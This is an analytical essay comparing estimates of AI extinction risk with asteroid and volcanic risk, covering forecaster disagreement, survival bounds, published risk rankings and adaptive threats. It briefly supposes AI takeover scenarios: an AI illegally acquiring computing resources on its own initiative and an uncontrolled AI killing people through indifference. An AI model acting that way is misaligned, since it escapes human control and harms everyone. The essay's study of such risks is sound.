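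*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* outlines a different method for asteroids that nobody has found. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, so they know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any observed. They then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to put enough dust in the sky to ruin farming worldwide.

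This last step is much less certain than an orbit. The chance that an asteroid causes human extinction is the chance that it hits multiplied by the chance that the impact kills everyone:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{impact}) \times P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{impact})$$

Observations can settle the first factor, but the second depends on how long the dust would stay up and whether a few people somewhere could keep growing food. If Tegmark's asteroid were certain to hit and astronomers gave it a 10% chance of causing extinction, they would be judging food supplies and human resilience, which are outside their expertise. Their estimate would then be much more like the AI researchers' 10%.

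If the doubt was about the orbit instead, astronomers would all be using much the same images and the same laws of motion, so it is hard to see why only half of them would give the asteroid at least 10%. On 18 February 2025, for example, when NASA's estimate for 2024 YR4 peaked at 3.1%, ESA's was 2.8%. A lasting split among astronomers would suggest that somebody had made an error. In his thought experiment, Tegmark imagines astronomers disagreeing in a way that is normal among AI researchers but would be very strange in astronomy.

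### Why the AI estimates are judgements

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the asteroid method in a 2024 essay to argue that nothing similar is possible for AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count past cases, but human extinction from AI has no good reference class. The second is to derive the probability from a theory, as astronomers do with orbits. Forecasters have tried this by assuming that a human-level AI would need about as many computations as a human brain, but the assumption is shaky, and it doesn't help determine whether people would lose control of such an AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor say produces "feelings dressed up as numbers".

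Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) spent months trying to change one another's minds. Very few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers too close to zero to read off the chart. These forecasts are now four years old and predate ChatGPT's effect on public opinion.

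Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk. This is the range in which the median would probably lie if the organisers had picked other experts of the same kind, not the range in which the risk itself probably lies. Surveying ten thousand experts would make the interval very narrow and show more precisely what researchers think, but the risk would be as uncertain as before. Astronomers, by contrast, can use more observations of an asteroid to work out where it will be in 2032.

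Narayanan and Kapoor think that when forecasters can't justify their numbers for rare events, their track records can't show whether to trust them either. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of getting the better score, or a trillion under another common scoring rule.

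This makes the problem look harder than it is, because the two imaginary forecasters answer different sets of questions, and luck on the ordinary ones outweighs the small difference on the rare ones. It is simpler to test only the events that a forecaster put at 1%. If the real probability of each is one in a million, almost certainly none of 300 such events will happen. If the forecaster's 1% is right, the chance that none will happen is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A few hundred questions about rare events would therefore be enough to identify a forecaster who exaggerates that much.

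The harder problem is that none of those questions would be about human extinction. Someone may be excellent at judging rare floods and coups and still have no idea about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) found no correlation between views on extinction risk and accuracy on the 38 tournament questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts scored about equally well overall.

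Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who took the tournament's numbers seriously to prefer the superforecasters' numbers. That advice now looks doubtful, though the poor forecast about a mathematics competition doesn't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction.

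### Why more data may not bring agreement

Two people with different opinions can end up agreeing if the evidence is strong enough. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, argues that evidence about asteroids is strong enough and evidence about AI is not. Evidence multiplies a person's odds by how many times more probable it is under one view than under the other. Suppose Anna thinks that an asteroid will probably hit the Earth, at odds of 9 to 1, and Ben thinks that it will probably miss, also at 9 to 1. New images then turn out to be a million times more probable if it is going to miss than if it is going to hit. Anna's probability of an impact falls to about 9 in a million, and Ben's to about 1 in 9 million. The gap between them shrinks from 80 percentage points to less than 0.001.

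If Anna puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 90% and Ben puts them at 10%, another year without one may not change either estimate, because both expected to get through it. The essay adds that some evidence would push them further apart. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software, Anna may conclude that AI is getting too powerful to control, while Ben may expect the shock to lead to better regulation and become more optimistic.

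In the surveys, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from AI was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, while AI went from mastering the board game Go to writing essays and computer programs. By contrast, the estimated probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth fell by a factor of more than 600 in five days.

But the essay overstates its case when it suggests that even a thousand years of safe AI would not affect the disagreement. That would be true only of a pessimist who expected no disaster in that time. Someone who predicts disaster soon after AI systems start running their own research, for example, will be wrong if the systems do so for decades without a disaster. Pessimists can make their view testable by saying when they expect the danger to begin.

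The essay also argues that no computer program could reliably classify possible futures by whether they contain a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might always recover later. This may be a problem for broad definitions of existential catastrophe, but not for extinction, which either has or hasn't happened by any given date.

The essay's sensible remedy is for people who disagree about AI to name events that they all think would have to come before a catastrophe, and to agree in advance whether seeing such an event should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources illegally and on its own initiative. For a new pandemic, the equivalent is sustained person-to-person transmission. Unless they agree on the direction beforehand, Anna and Ben could each claim the event as support.

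### Why an unreliable estimate is not a low one

Judged probabilities can be useful even though they aren't measurements, because the alternative is usually a word such as "unlikely" or "negligible", which different people understand very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from an optimist, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. The disagreement became visible only because Khan gave a number.

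Stating probabilities as numbers also makes it possible to check whether someone's views are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out a whole country at 1%. If the attack happens, the sceptic can raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 10,000 at most, because anything higher would mean that one in a million was too low to begin with. Someone who started with 10% for extinction and 80% for the attack can go no higher than 12.5%. The attack could therefore raise the sceptic's estimate a hundredfold but the other person's by no more than a quarter, a difference that would be hard to see if they had only said "unlikely" and "quite likely".

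Forecasts can work for events that have no obvious reference class. In December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and the invasion began on 24 February. These forecasters had troop movements to follow and found out within weeks whether they were right. Forecasts of extinction have neither advantage, so this success only weakly supports them.

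An unreliable estimate of a risk is not evidence that the risk is low. A doctor who throws out a faulty blood test hasn't shown that the patient is healthy. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule also penalises a forecaster infinitely for giving zero probability to something that then happens, so it is safer to guess high. These are fair points, but they don't show whether the true figure is half the median or a millionth of it.

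The essay deliberately leaves out reasons why forecasters might guess too low. Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of proof is on those who want governments to restrict AI, because a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone can accept this principle about the use of power and still think the risk is high. But the essay also says that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is a claim about a quantity it says nobody can estimate. A reader made this objection in the comments. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

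Another comment points out that asteroid and AI risk estimates measure different things. Astronomers calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit if nobody tries to stop it. If they included the chance of a successful deflection, the number would be lower, and a government might wrongly conclude that it didn't need to act. AI has no such baseline because people build it and try to make it safe at the same time. In the 2026 forecasts, some participants gave lower numbers because they expected a smaller disaster to come first and frighten governments into acting. Their estimates were therefore low partly because they expected other people to take the risk seriously.

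In their later *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread slowly, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. They recommend making society more resilient as the main approach to policy. Their position does not require an estimate of the probability of extinction.

### Starting before the danger is close

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses an asteroid to make a different argument that doesn't rely on a survey. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks whether people who found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069 would say it was too soon to worry. They would start work immediately, because they couldn't know in advance how long a solution would take. Russell is replying to people who dismiss AI risk as remote, such as Ng, who said in 2016 that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation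 on Mars.

The benefit of deflecting an asteroid early is easy to calculate. To turn a direct hit into a miss, a spacecraft has to shift the asteroid by about one Earth radius, or 6,378 km. If we ignore orbital details, a push ten years before impact needs to change the asteroid's speed by only 2 centimetres per second. The required change rises to 20 centimetres per second one year before impact and about 2.4 metres per second one month before, more than a hundred times the ten-year figure.

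Space agencies are preparing for a dangerous asteroid without waiting to find one. In the 1990s NASA began a systematic search for near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it has found the great majority of them. In September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one, and cut the time each orbit takes by about half an hour. Both projects made sense even though the chance of a major impact in any given century is tiny, because they cost little compared with the damage an impact could do, and no one could have improvised them in the last few months before one.

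The same reasoning works for AI if the risk is high enough to be worth some effort, a solution will take a long time, and early work will still be useful later. The last condition is the most doubtful. An asteroid obeys the same physics when it arrives as when somebody first spots it, but the most dangerous AI systems may be quite unlike the ones researchers can study in advance. Tegmark calls it naive to assume that superintelligence will come from ever larger versions of today's language models. If he is right, some of the safety research on those models may be wasted. Training inspectors and setting up ways to report accidents would probably be useful whatever the design.

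Russell's asteroid is due in a particular year, but the timing of advanced AI is uncertain, which makes an early start more important. In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. The 2047 date was 13 years sooner than the one in the survey a year earlier. If preparations take 20 years, they would have to begin in 2027 to be finished by 2047, and would have had to begin in 2007 to be finished by 2027.

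### Tegmark's argument without the measurement

If AI researchers have not measured anything, Tegmark's second premise becomes roughly that many people who work on AI think there is a real chance it will kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's power. That is still worth knowing. AI Impacts notes that people used to say nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, which would have been reassuring if true. The surveys show that it is false, even if every number in them is a guess.

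The third premise, that both estimates deserve the same response, does not hold as originally stated. The response to 2024 YR4 is a useful guide. When its estimated probability of impact was 3.1%, astronomers pointed more telescopes at it rather than launching a deflection mission, because observing was cheap and would almost certainly show, years before the possible impact, whether it would hit Earth. An asteroid large enough to threaten extinction would justify preparing a deflection mission at the same time, but more observations would still come first.

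Studying the risk more closely is a good response for AI too, but nobody can count on it to settle the question in time. So there is reason to develop better tests and agreed warning signs now, and to begin preparations that take a long time without waiting for researchers to agree. Both steps fit Russell's argument and don't depend on the risk being 10%.

The case for more expensive measures, such as stopping the development of advanced AI, depends more on the probability of extinction. If a measure is justified when it removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster of 2022 should both support it, whichever of them is closer to the truth. If it is justified only when the risk is above 1%, the expert should support it, with an estimate of 3%, but the superforecaster should not, with an estimate of 0.38%. An astronomer in that position would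 make more observations. People arguing about AI have to examine the reasons for each estimate, because a bigger survey would only measure more precisely how many researchers hold each view.

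## Volcanoes, vulnerability and the ranking of risks

Astronomers can determine whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but how many people it would kill depends partly on how those people live. Volcanoes offer better evidence about this because humans have lived through eruptions of almost every size, first as scattered hunter-gatherers and now as more than eight billion people who depend on farms, power grids and container ships. Several published risk assessments also include both supervolcanoes and AI, and how the two compare depends heavily on whether one counts only extinction or lesser disasters too.

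### Toba and the people who lived through it

The eruption of Mount Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago was probably the largest that humans have witnessed. It threw out roughly a thousand times as much material as Pinatubo, in the Philippines, did in 1991. In the 1990s, some researchers suggested that Toba had nearly wiped out *Homo sapiens*. They thought that sulphur from the eruption had dimmed the Sun and caused a volcanic winter, and that the human population had shrunk to a small number of survivors from whom everyone alive today descends (a bottleneck).

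Some climate models supported this idea. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, cites one that gave global cooling of 8 to 17°C. The result depends on how much sulphur reached the upper atmosphere. Estimates range from 100 million to 9 billion tonnes, but evidence from polar ice now suggests about 200 million. *Marine records reveal multiple phases of Toba's last volcanic activity* accepts that Toba may have caused a bottleneck, but argues that the main phase probably consisted of six eruptions spread over about 10,000 years. If so, each eruption would have released only part of the total sulphur.

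The most detailed evidence comes from the bottom of Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, studied about 450 years of mud, including a layer of Toba ash 0.3 millimetres thick. The mud builds up in yearly pairs of layers. A light layer forms in the main dry season, when cool air and wind stir the lake and bring up nutrients that make microscopic algae called diatoms bloom. A dark layer forms during the rest of the year. The mud from the 260 years before the eruption has hardly any light layers. Just above the ash there is a thick one, followed by a faint dark layer, which points to a cool, dry year with poor rains. The effect had gone by the third year.

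The mud also puts an upper limit on the cooling. Cooling of more than about 2°C would have mixed the lake to the bottom and destroyed the fine layers. The chemical traces of mixing after Toba cover only about a quarter of the range in the whole record, so Park and colleagues put the cooling at around 0.5°C at most. They conclude that the eruption probably had no significant effect on people in Africa.

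Evidence from one lake can't rule out worse conditions elsewhere, and Park and colleagues make an exception for places where thick ash fell, such as parts of India. But *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago* (Clarkson, Harris and colleagues, 2020) found that people lived there before and after the eruption. This finding and the evidence that most great apes had no population collapse at the time make a bottleneck caused by Toba look unlikely. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks it unlikely that Toba came close to wiping out humans, and reports that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could cause human extinction.

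Another eruption like Toba could seriously harm people today. Mani and colleagues describe simulations in which a similar eruption now would cool and dry most of the world, with southern Africa and India among the few exceptions. Hunter-gatherers could move or eat something else in a bad year, but billions of people now depend on a few large farming regions, and losing any one of them could lead to famine, higher prices and conflict.

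### How often the largest eruptions happen

A supereruption is an eruption that produces at least a trillion tonnes of material, about 1,000 cubic kilometres of loose ash and pumice. Estimates of how often supereruptions happen differ by a factor of more than sixty.

| Estimate | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from 2004 | 45,000 to 714,000 years | 0.01% to 0.2% |
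| Estimate from 2018, allowing for missing eruptions | 17,000 years (range 5,200 to 48,000) | 0.6% (range 0.2% to 1.9%) |
| Estimate from 2018, using the recorded eruptions as they stand | 78,000 years | 0.13% |
| Longer of the two figures in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' list | 1.1 million years | 0.009% |

The 17,000-year figure comes from the statistician Jonathan Rougier and colleagues, in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* (2018). Older eruptions are more likely to be missing from geological records, and Rougier's team tried to allow for this and for the rounding of eruption sizes. The new interval is only slightly longer than the age of civilisation, whereas the 2004 range was comfortably longer, as Rougier points out in the University of Bristol's *Time between world-changing volcanic super-eruptions less than previously thought*.

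Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, deliberately left the records uncorrected and used only the periods for which they look complete. For the largest eruptions, this gave fewer than 30 cases in just over two million years, or one every 78,000 years.

The longest estimate, an average of 1.1 million years between eruptions, fits poorly with the recent record. According to Baum, Rougier's team lists four eruptions in the past 100,000 years that reached the threshold: Toba and one each in New Zealand, Japan and Guatemala. If the estimate were right, the chance of four or more in that time would be about 1 in 380,000. It could still be right for much bigger eruptions. Toba produced about ten times the threshold amount, while the other three were close to it. One eruption of Toba's size in 100,000 years would not be very surprising, even if such eruptions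 happened only once every 1.1 million years on average.

Papale found that the gaps between eruptions of a given size follow the pattern expected of random, independent events. The chance of another supereruption somewhere on Earth therefore doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened, so one can't be "overdue", as people sometimes say.

### Smaller eruptions in a connected world

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010 and produced about 500 million tonnes of material, a twenty-thousandth of Toba's output. It shut down air travel across northern Europe. The same eruption at the time of Toba, 74,000 years ago, would not have caused this disruption because nobody relied on air travel.

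An eruption can do far more damage than its size suggests if it happens near a place the rest of the world relies on. Baum reports that Mani and two co-authors identified seven such places in 2021. They include the Strait of Malacca, a major shipping route, and Taiwan, which makes many of the world's semiconductors. Mani's team suggested that an eruption in one of these places might cause a global catastrophe. Baum is more cautious and calls the effects deeply uncertain, which seems right. Shipping companies can find other routes, as they did when the Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal, but a ruined chip factory takes years to replace.

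Volcanologists measure eruptions on an eight-point scale. For large eruptions, each step means roughly ten times as much material. A supereruption is an 8. The most recent 7 was Tambora, in Indonesia, in 1815. Mani and colleagues put the chance of another 7 this century at about one in six, based on an interval of 625 years between eruptions of that size. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* gives a similar rate of roughly two every thousand years, but Papale's rates imply one every 2,800 years, or about 3.5% a century.

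*Four Global Catastrophic Risks* also describes what an eruption rated 7 would do. Hot ash and rock would bury everything within about 100 kilometres. Further out, more than 10 centimetres of ash would destroy between a fifth and all of the crops, and more than 30 centimetres would put farmland out of use for years. Across the whole ash-fall area, the average loss of buildings and infrastructure might be 3–5%. The same eruption could cost trillions of dollars in Japan or Italy but might cost fairly little in parts of Alaska, because exposure and vulnerability differ.

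An eruption could damage harvests far beyond the area where its ash falls. *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* summarises work by Puma and colleagues, who modelled what seven past eruptions would do to today's wheat, maize, rice and soybean crops. A repeat of the 1783 Laki eruption in Iceland could reduce harvests by as much food as 2.9 billion people eat in a year. Laki was only a 4 on the scale, but the scale measures the amount of rock and ash, and cooling depends on sulphur. The 2.9 billion figure is not a forecast of deaths, because people could draw on stocks and eat grain that now goes to animals. The death toll would also depend on whether governments shared food or banned exports.

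### What 200,000 years of survival leaves out

Baum uses this kind of evidence to argue against treating human survival in general as a guide to natural risk. Society has changed greatly over the past 200,000 years, while the hazards have hardly changed. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and today's global version is much younger. Early humans' survival of eruptions and impacts is therefore weak evidence that modern civilisation would survive them.

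Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. A storm like the Carrington Event of 1859 does practically no harm to human bodies, so such storms would have been harmless for almost all of human history. Estimates of their frequency range from once a century to once in 500 years, so early humans must have lived through hundreds of them. Their survival is no evidence of what the next storm will do to power grids.

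The survival bound is weaker for outcomes with a shorter track record. For extinction, 200,000 years of survival gave a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year, or 0.12% a century. For the collapse of civilisation everywhere, only the past 10,000 years count, and the ceiling rises to 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century. For a civilisation that depends on electricity and worldwide trade, we have perhaps a century of experience, and the ceiling is 90% a century. A risk of 90% isn't credible, but the survival record can't rule it out.

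Whether this matters depends on how bad a collapse would be compared with extinction. Baum represents this with a weight, *w*, which is the expected loss from a collapse divided by the loss from extinction. The overall size of a risk is then

$$P(\text{extinction}) + w \times P(\text{collapse})$$

Suppose a hazard has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction this century and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collapse, and let *w* be the weight given to a collapse relative to extinction. If survivors would almost certainly rebuild and *w* is 0.001, collapse contributes a tenth as much to the total as extinction does. If *w* is 0.5, it contributes fifty times as much. Bostrom and Ord think survivors would very probably recover, which makes *w* small for anyone concerned mainly with the distant future. Baum is less optimistic, and says nobody knows enough to assume that *w* is close to either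 0 or 1. For someone concerned mainly with people alive today, a disaster that killed half of them would have a weight of about 0.5 whatever happened afterwards.

Baum also argues that the line between natural and anthropogenic risk is blurred, and that it may be better to drop it. Seven times between 1990 and 2018, an object from space hit the atmosphere and some country's armed forces reacted. In 1967 a solar storm interfered with American early-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. If either sort of event had started a nuclear war, it would make little sense to ask whether the disaster was natural. An exploding star is the only purely natural risk on Baum's list, because nothing people do now would change the outcome.

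This is convincing about damage, but less so about frequency. Impacts happen at the same long-term rate even if one could now start a war, so geologists and astronomers can estimate their frequency from old evidence. AI risk has no comparable natural rate, since people decide how often dangerous systems get built as well as how much harm they can do. The distinction between natural and anthropogenic risk is therefore worth keeping.

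The best reply to Baum's main argument is that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues made a claim only about extinction, while modern fragility mostly affects the risk of collapse. A failed power grid could starve a city without endangering a herder in Mongolia. Baum accepts part of this reply, agreeing that the long human record makes common natural hazards that nobody could survive unlikely. Baum still worries that extinction could follow if people lost skills they once had, and imagines a future in which civilisation collapses and nobody knows how to live by subsistence farming, though people today still know how. The most serious exception to the reply is natural pandemics, because modern travel helps them spread.

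The bound therefore still holds for most natural extinction risk. But it can support the claim that eruptions matter less than AI only if that claim is about extinction, because it provides very little information about the risk of collapse.

### Assessments that put AI beside natural hazards

The best-known ranking is in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance that each of several risks would cause an existential catastrophe, such as extinction or permanent collapse, within the next hundred years.

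| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next century | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1 billion | Frequency |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million | Frequency, telescope surveys, some judgement about survival |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Frequency, then judgement about survival and recovery |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement, helped by climate models |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Climate models, then judgement |
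| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Judgement |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 | Judgement |

The estimates rise as the evidence gets thinner, so they deserve different amounts of trust. The high ones could still be right, because a new hazard could be both very dangerous and hard to study. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes Ord as saying that the estimates are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", and adds that they must still involve some guesswork. Thorstad, a critic, finds Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh also mentions a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophes that put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%, close to Ord's total. This agreement adds little support, because both figures are based on judgement.

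The order of the list is more secure than the numbers. Ord's figure for AI, 10%, is a thousand times his figure for supervolcanoes, so it could be a hundred times too high and still be the larger of the two. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, which is far below Ord's figure for AI but still 38 times his figure for supervolcanoes. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million would reverse the order, and no record of past cases could prove them wrong.

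The US government commissioned a different kind of assessment after Congress required one in a 2022 law, covering the risks of both global catastrophe and extinction over the next 30 years. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, a policy research organisation, examined AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. (This is Anu Narayanan, not the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.)

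Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption occurs about every 15,000 years, an asteroid impact big enough to devastate a country about every 100,000 years, and one big enough to cause worldwide devastation about every 10 million years. They report published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. They give no number for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, which they call "deeply uncertain" because it depends on human decisions, and they say there is little evidence or rigorous modelling to go on.

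Their assessment therefore can't confirm or refute Ord's ranking. They expect the risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids to stay the same or fall over the next decade, and the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics to rise because of human activity. The risk from AI also appears to be rising, but they can't say by how much.

They also point out a problem that affects any list like Ord's. They think one of the worst things AI could do is make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous. A virus that a group designed using an AI system would belong under both AI and pandemics. Ord's 1 in 10 is for unaligned AI, so a virus that people designed on purpose would count towards the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. An estimate of the total risk from AI, including misuse, would have to include some of the risk from other rows.

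ÓhÉigeartaigh asks only what could kill everyone and how likely it is. The review sets no single period, though most of its estimates are for the coming century. It concludes that threats not caused by humans are extremely unlikely to cause extinction, based mainly on how often such events happen. For example, astronomers have tracked 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and the chance that one of that size will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. The chance of extinction is lower still, since people might well survive an impact.

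For human-made threats, ÓhÉigeartaigh finds much more uncertainty and offers no new figures. ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that nuclear war or environmental damage could kill everyone. The review describes how an AI system that people had lost control of might kill everyone out of indifference, for instance by altering the environment on a large scale for its own purposes. The only evidence of likelihood it cites for AI is Ord's estimate and a survey of AI researchers. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the greatest direct risk of extinction may come from technologies that don't exist yet, which can't be ranked.

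The review also warns against treating the hazards separately, since a list of separate probabilities leaves out combinations of them. Several of the great mass extinctions probably had more than one cause, and a world recovering from a nuclear war might be unable to organise a mission to deflect an asteroid.

National governments usually compare risks over much shorter periods. The British government's National Risk Register for 2023 scores volcanic eruptions, severe space weather and pandemics on their likelihood within five years and the harm a reasonable worst case would do to the country. It describes AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, and gives it no score. The register is useful for emergency planning, such as deciding how many generators to buy, but it can't be used to judge whether AI is more dangerous than a volcano.

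### Are eruptions and asteroids more dangerous than AI?

Poole claims that other catastrophes that could cause human extinction, "or at least a very bad few decades for billions of people", are "much more dangerous in the real world" than AI. This conflates two outcomes, and the claim does not hold up equally well for both.

The available figures don't support the claim that eruptions and asteroids are much more likely than AI to cause extinction. Ord estimates the risk from supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000 a century, even counting collapses without recovery, and the risk from asteroids at a hundredth of that. The risk of extinction from AI would have to be well below 1 in 10,000 for eruptions to be much more dangerous. That is possible, but Poole gives no estimate for AI and compares putting numbers on such events to "blindfold darts". If nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe,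 there is no basis for calling an asteroid more likely. Poole's reason for doubt is that no one knows how to build a superintelligence or how it would behave. Someone sure that nobody will ever build one could fairly put the risk near zero, but that would be a judgement about AI, which the record of asteroids and eruptions can't support.

The gap is much narrower for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The chance of a supereruption is about 0.6% a century, and not every supereruption would kill that many people. AI is therefore still the larger risk, but by a factor of at least 3 to 17 rather than the thousand in Ord's list. If the chance of a supereruption were 1.9%, the top of Rougier and colleagues' range,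 and every supereruption were that deadly, the risk would almost match the lower AI figure.

Eruptions like Tambora are more frequent, so they could pose as large a risk as AI. With a one in six chance of such an eruption this century, about one in eight of them would have to kill a tenth of humanity to equal the 2% for AI. History suggests that one in eight is too high. Tambora killed about 92,000 people on nearby islands, mostly through hot ash flows and starvation, and an unknown number through poor harvests elsewhere. All 11 disasters since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population were epidemics, wars or famines, though an eruption may have contributed to some of the famines. Today's food trade could make the next eruption deadlier than Tambora, or less deadly by moving grain to where it is needed.

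Poole's claim is most plausible for disasters that fall short of mass death. A solar storm that blacks out a continent or an eruption that ruins harvests for several years is fairly likely within a lifetime or two, and the evidence for this comes from past events. Forecasters have much less evidence about AI disasters of that size. Volcanoes are also far more dangerous than AI if "dangerous in the real world" means having already killed people.

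Even a correct ranking would not settle where to spend money. Poole notes that only about 30% of the world's active volcanoes are monitored for signs of an eruption. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, but better warnings and food reserves could reduce deaths. If such measures halved the risk that Ord puts at 1 in 10,000, they would remove a risk of 1 in 20,000, as much as lowering his estimated risk from AI by one two-thousandth. If the volcano work cost less than that reduction in AI risk, it would be the better use of the money, even though volcanoes rank far below AI.

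## Adaptive risk: hazards that respond to defences

The benefit of a defence is easier to estimate when the hazard doesn't react to it. Astronomers at one point put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth at 3.1%, and publishing that figure had no effect on the asteroid's path. Deflecting it would not have made any other asteroid more likely to strike. Planners could treat the probability as fixed until new observations came in.

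A risk is adaptive if its source changes in response to defences, either by evolving or by planning. Terrorists, for example, can read a risk estimate, see which targets have guards and attack a different one, so a probability calculated before the guards arrived may be wrong afterwards. If AI risk is adaptive, some methods that work well for natural hazards will give wrong answers about it.

### Two sites and one barrier

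Suppose a disaster at either of two sites, A and B, would cause 100 million dollars in damage, and the government can afford one barrier. Each year, A has a 9% chance of flooding and B has a 1% chance. The expected loss is 10 million dollars a year, 9 million of it at A, so a barrier that fully protects A removes 90% of the expected loss.

If the hazard is an attacker instead of a flood, with a 10% chance each year of striking the weaker site, the attacker goes to B once the barrier protects A. The expected loss is still 10 million dollars a year, so the barrier saves nothing. This would be true even if nine of the last ten attacks had been on A, because they all happened before the barrier was built.

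The result depends on the attacker knowing about the barrier and finding B just as attractive and easy to reach. If B were harder to reach, some attacks would fail or never happen, so the barrier would provide some protection.

The government might do better by dividing its money among sites. Suppose that the damage prevented at a site is proportional to how much of the barrier is built, so half a barrier prevents half the damage.

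| Division of the barrier | Yearly loss from floods (millions of dollars) | Yearly loss from the attacker (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| All at A | 1 | 10 |
| 90% at A, 10% at B | 1.8 | 9 |
| Half at each | 5 | 5 |

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, solved the general problem, also assuming that protection grows in proportion to spending. They found that it is best to concentrate resources where they do the most good when the hazard is chance, and to spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when it is an opponent. Neither policy matches the common practice of spending in proportion to risk, so the 90:10 division in the table, which follows that practice, is not the best choice against either hazard.

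### Attackers who try harder or give up

An attacker can also respond to a defence without changing targets. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose how much effort to spend. In one of their illustrations, the chance that an attack succeeds is

$$P = \frac{a}{10\,(a+d+c)}$$

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the defender's spending and *c* is the protection that the site had to begin with. The attacker gains *u* from a success and weighs this against the effort. The best choice of effort is

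$$a = \sqrt{\frac{u\,(d+c)}{10}} - (d+c)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows what happens when *c* is 1 and success is worth 1,000 units of effort to the attacker.

| Defender's spending | Attacker's effort | Chance of success | Chance if effort had stayed at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 16 | 8% | 6.9% |
| 24 | 25 | 5% | 2.6% |
| 63 | 16 | 2% | 1.2% |
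| 99 | 0 | 0 | 0.8% |

The first three units of spending cut the risk only from 9% to 8%, because the attacker responds by nearly doubling the effort. A defender who expected the attacker to carry on as before would have predicted a fall to 6.9%. But at 99 units the attack is no longer worth making and the risk disappears. Deterrence can make an opponent easier to deal with than a flood, since building a barrier does not make a river less likely to rise.

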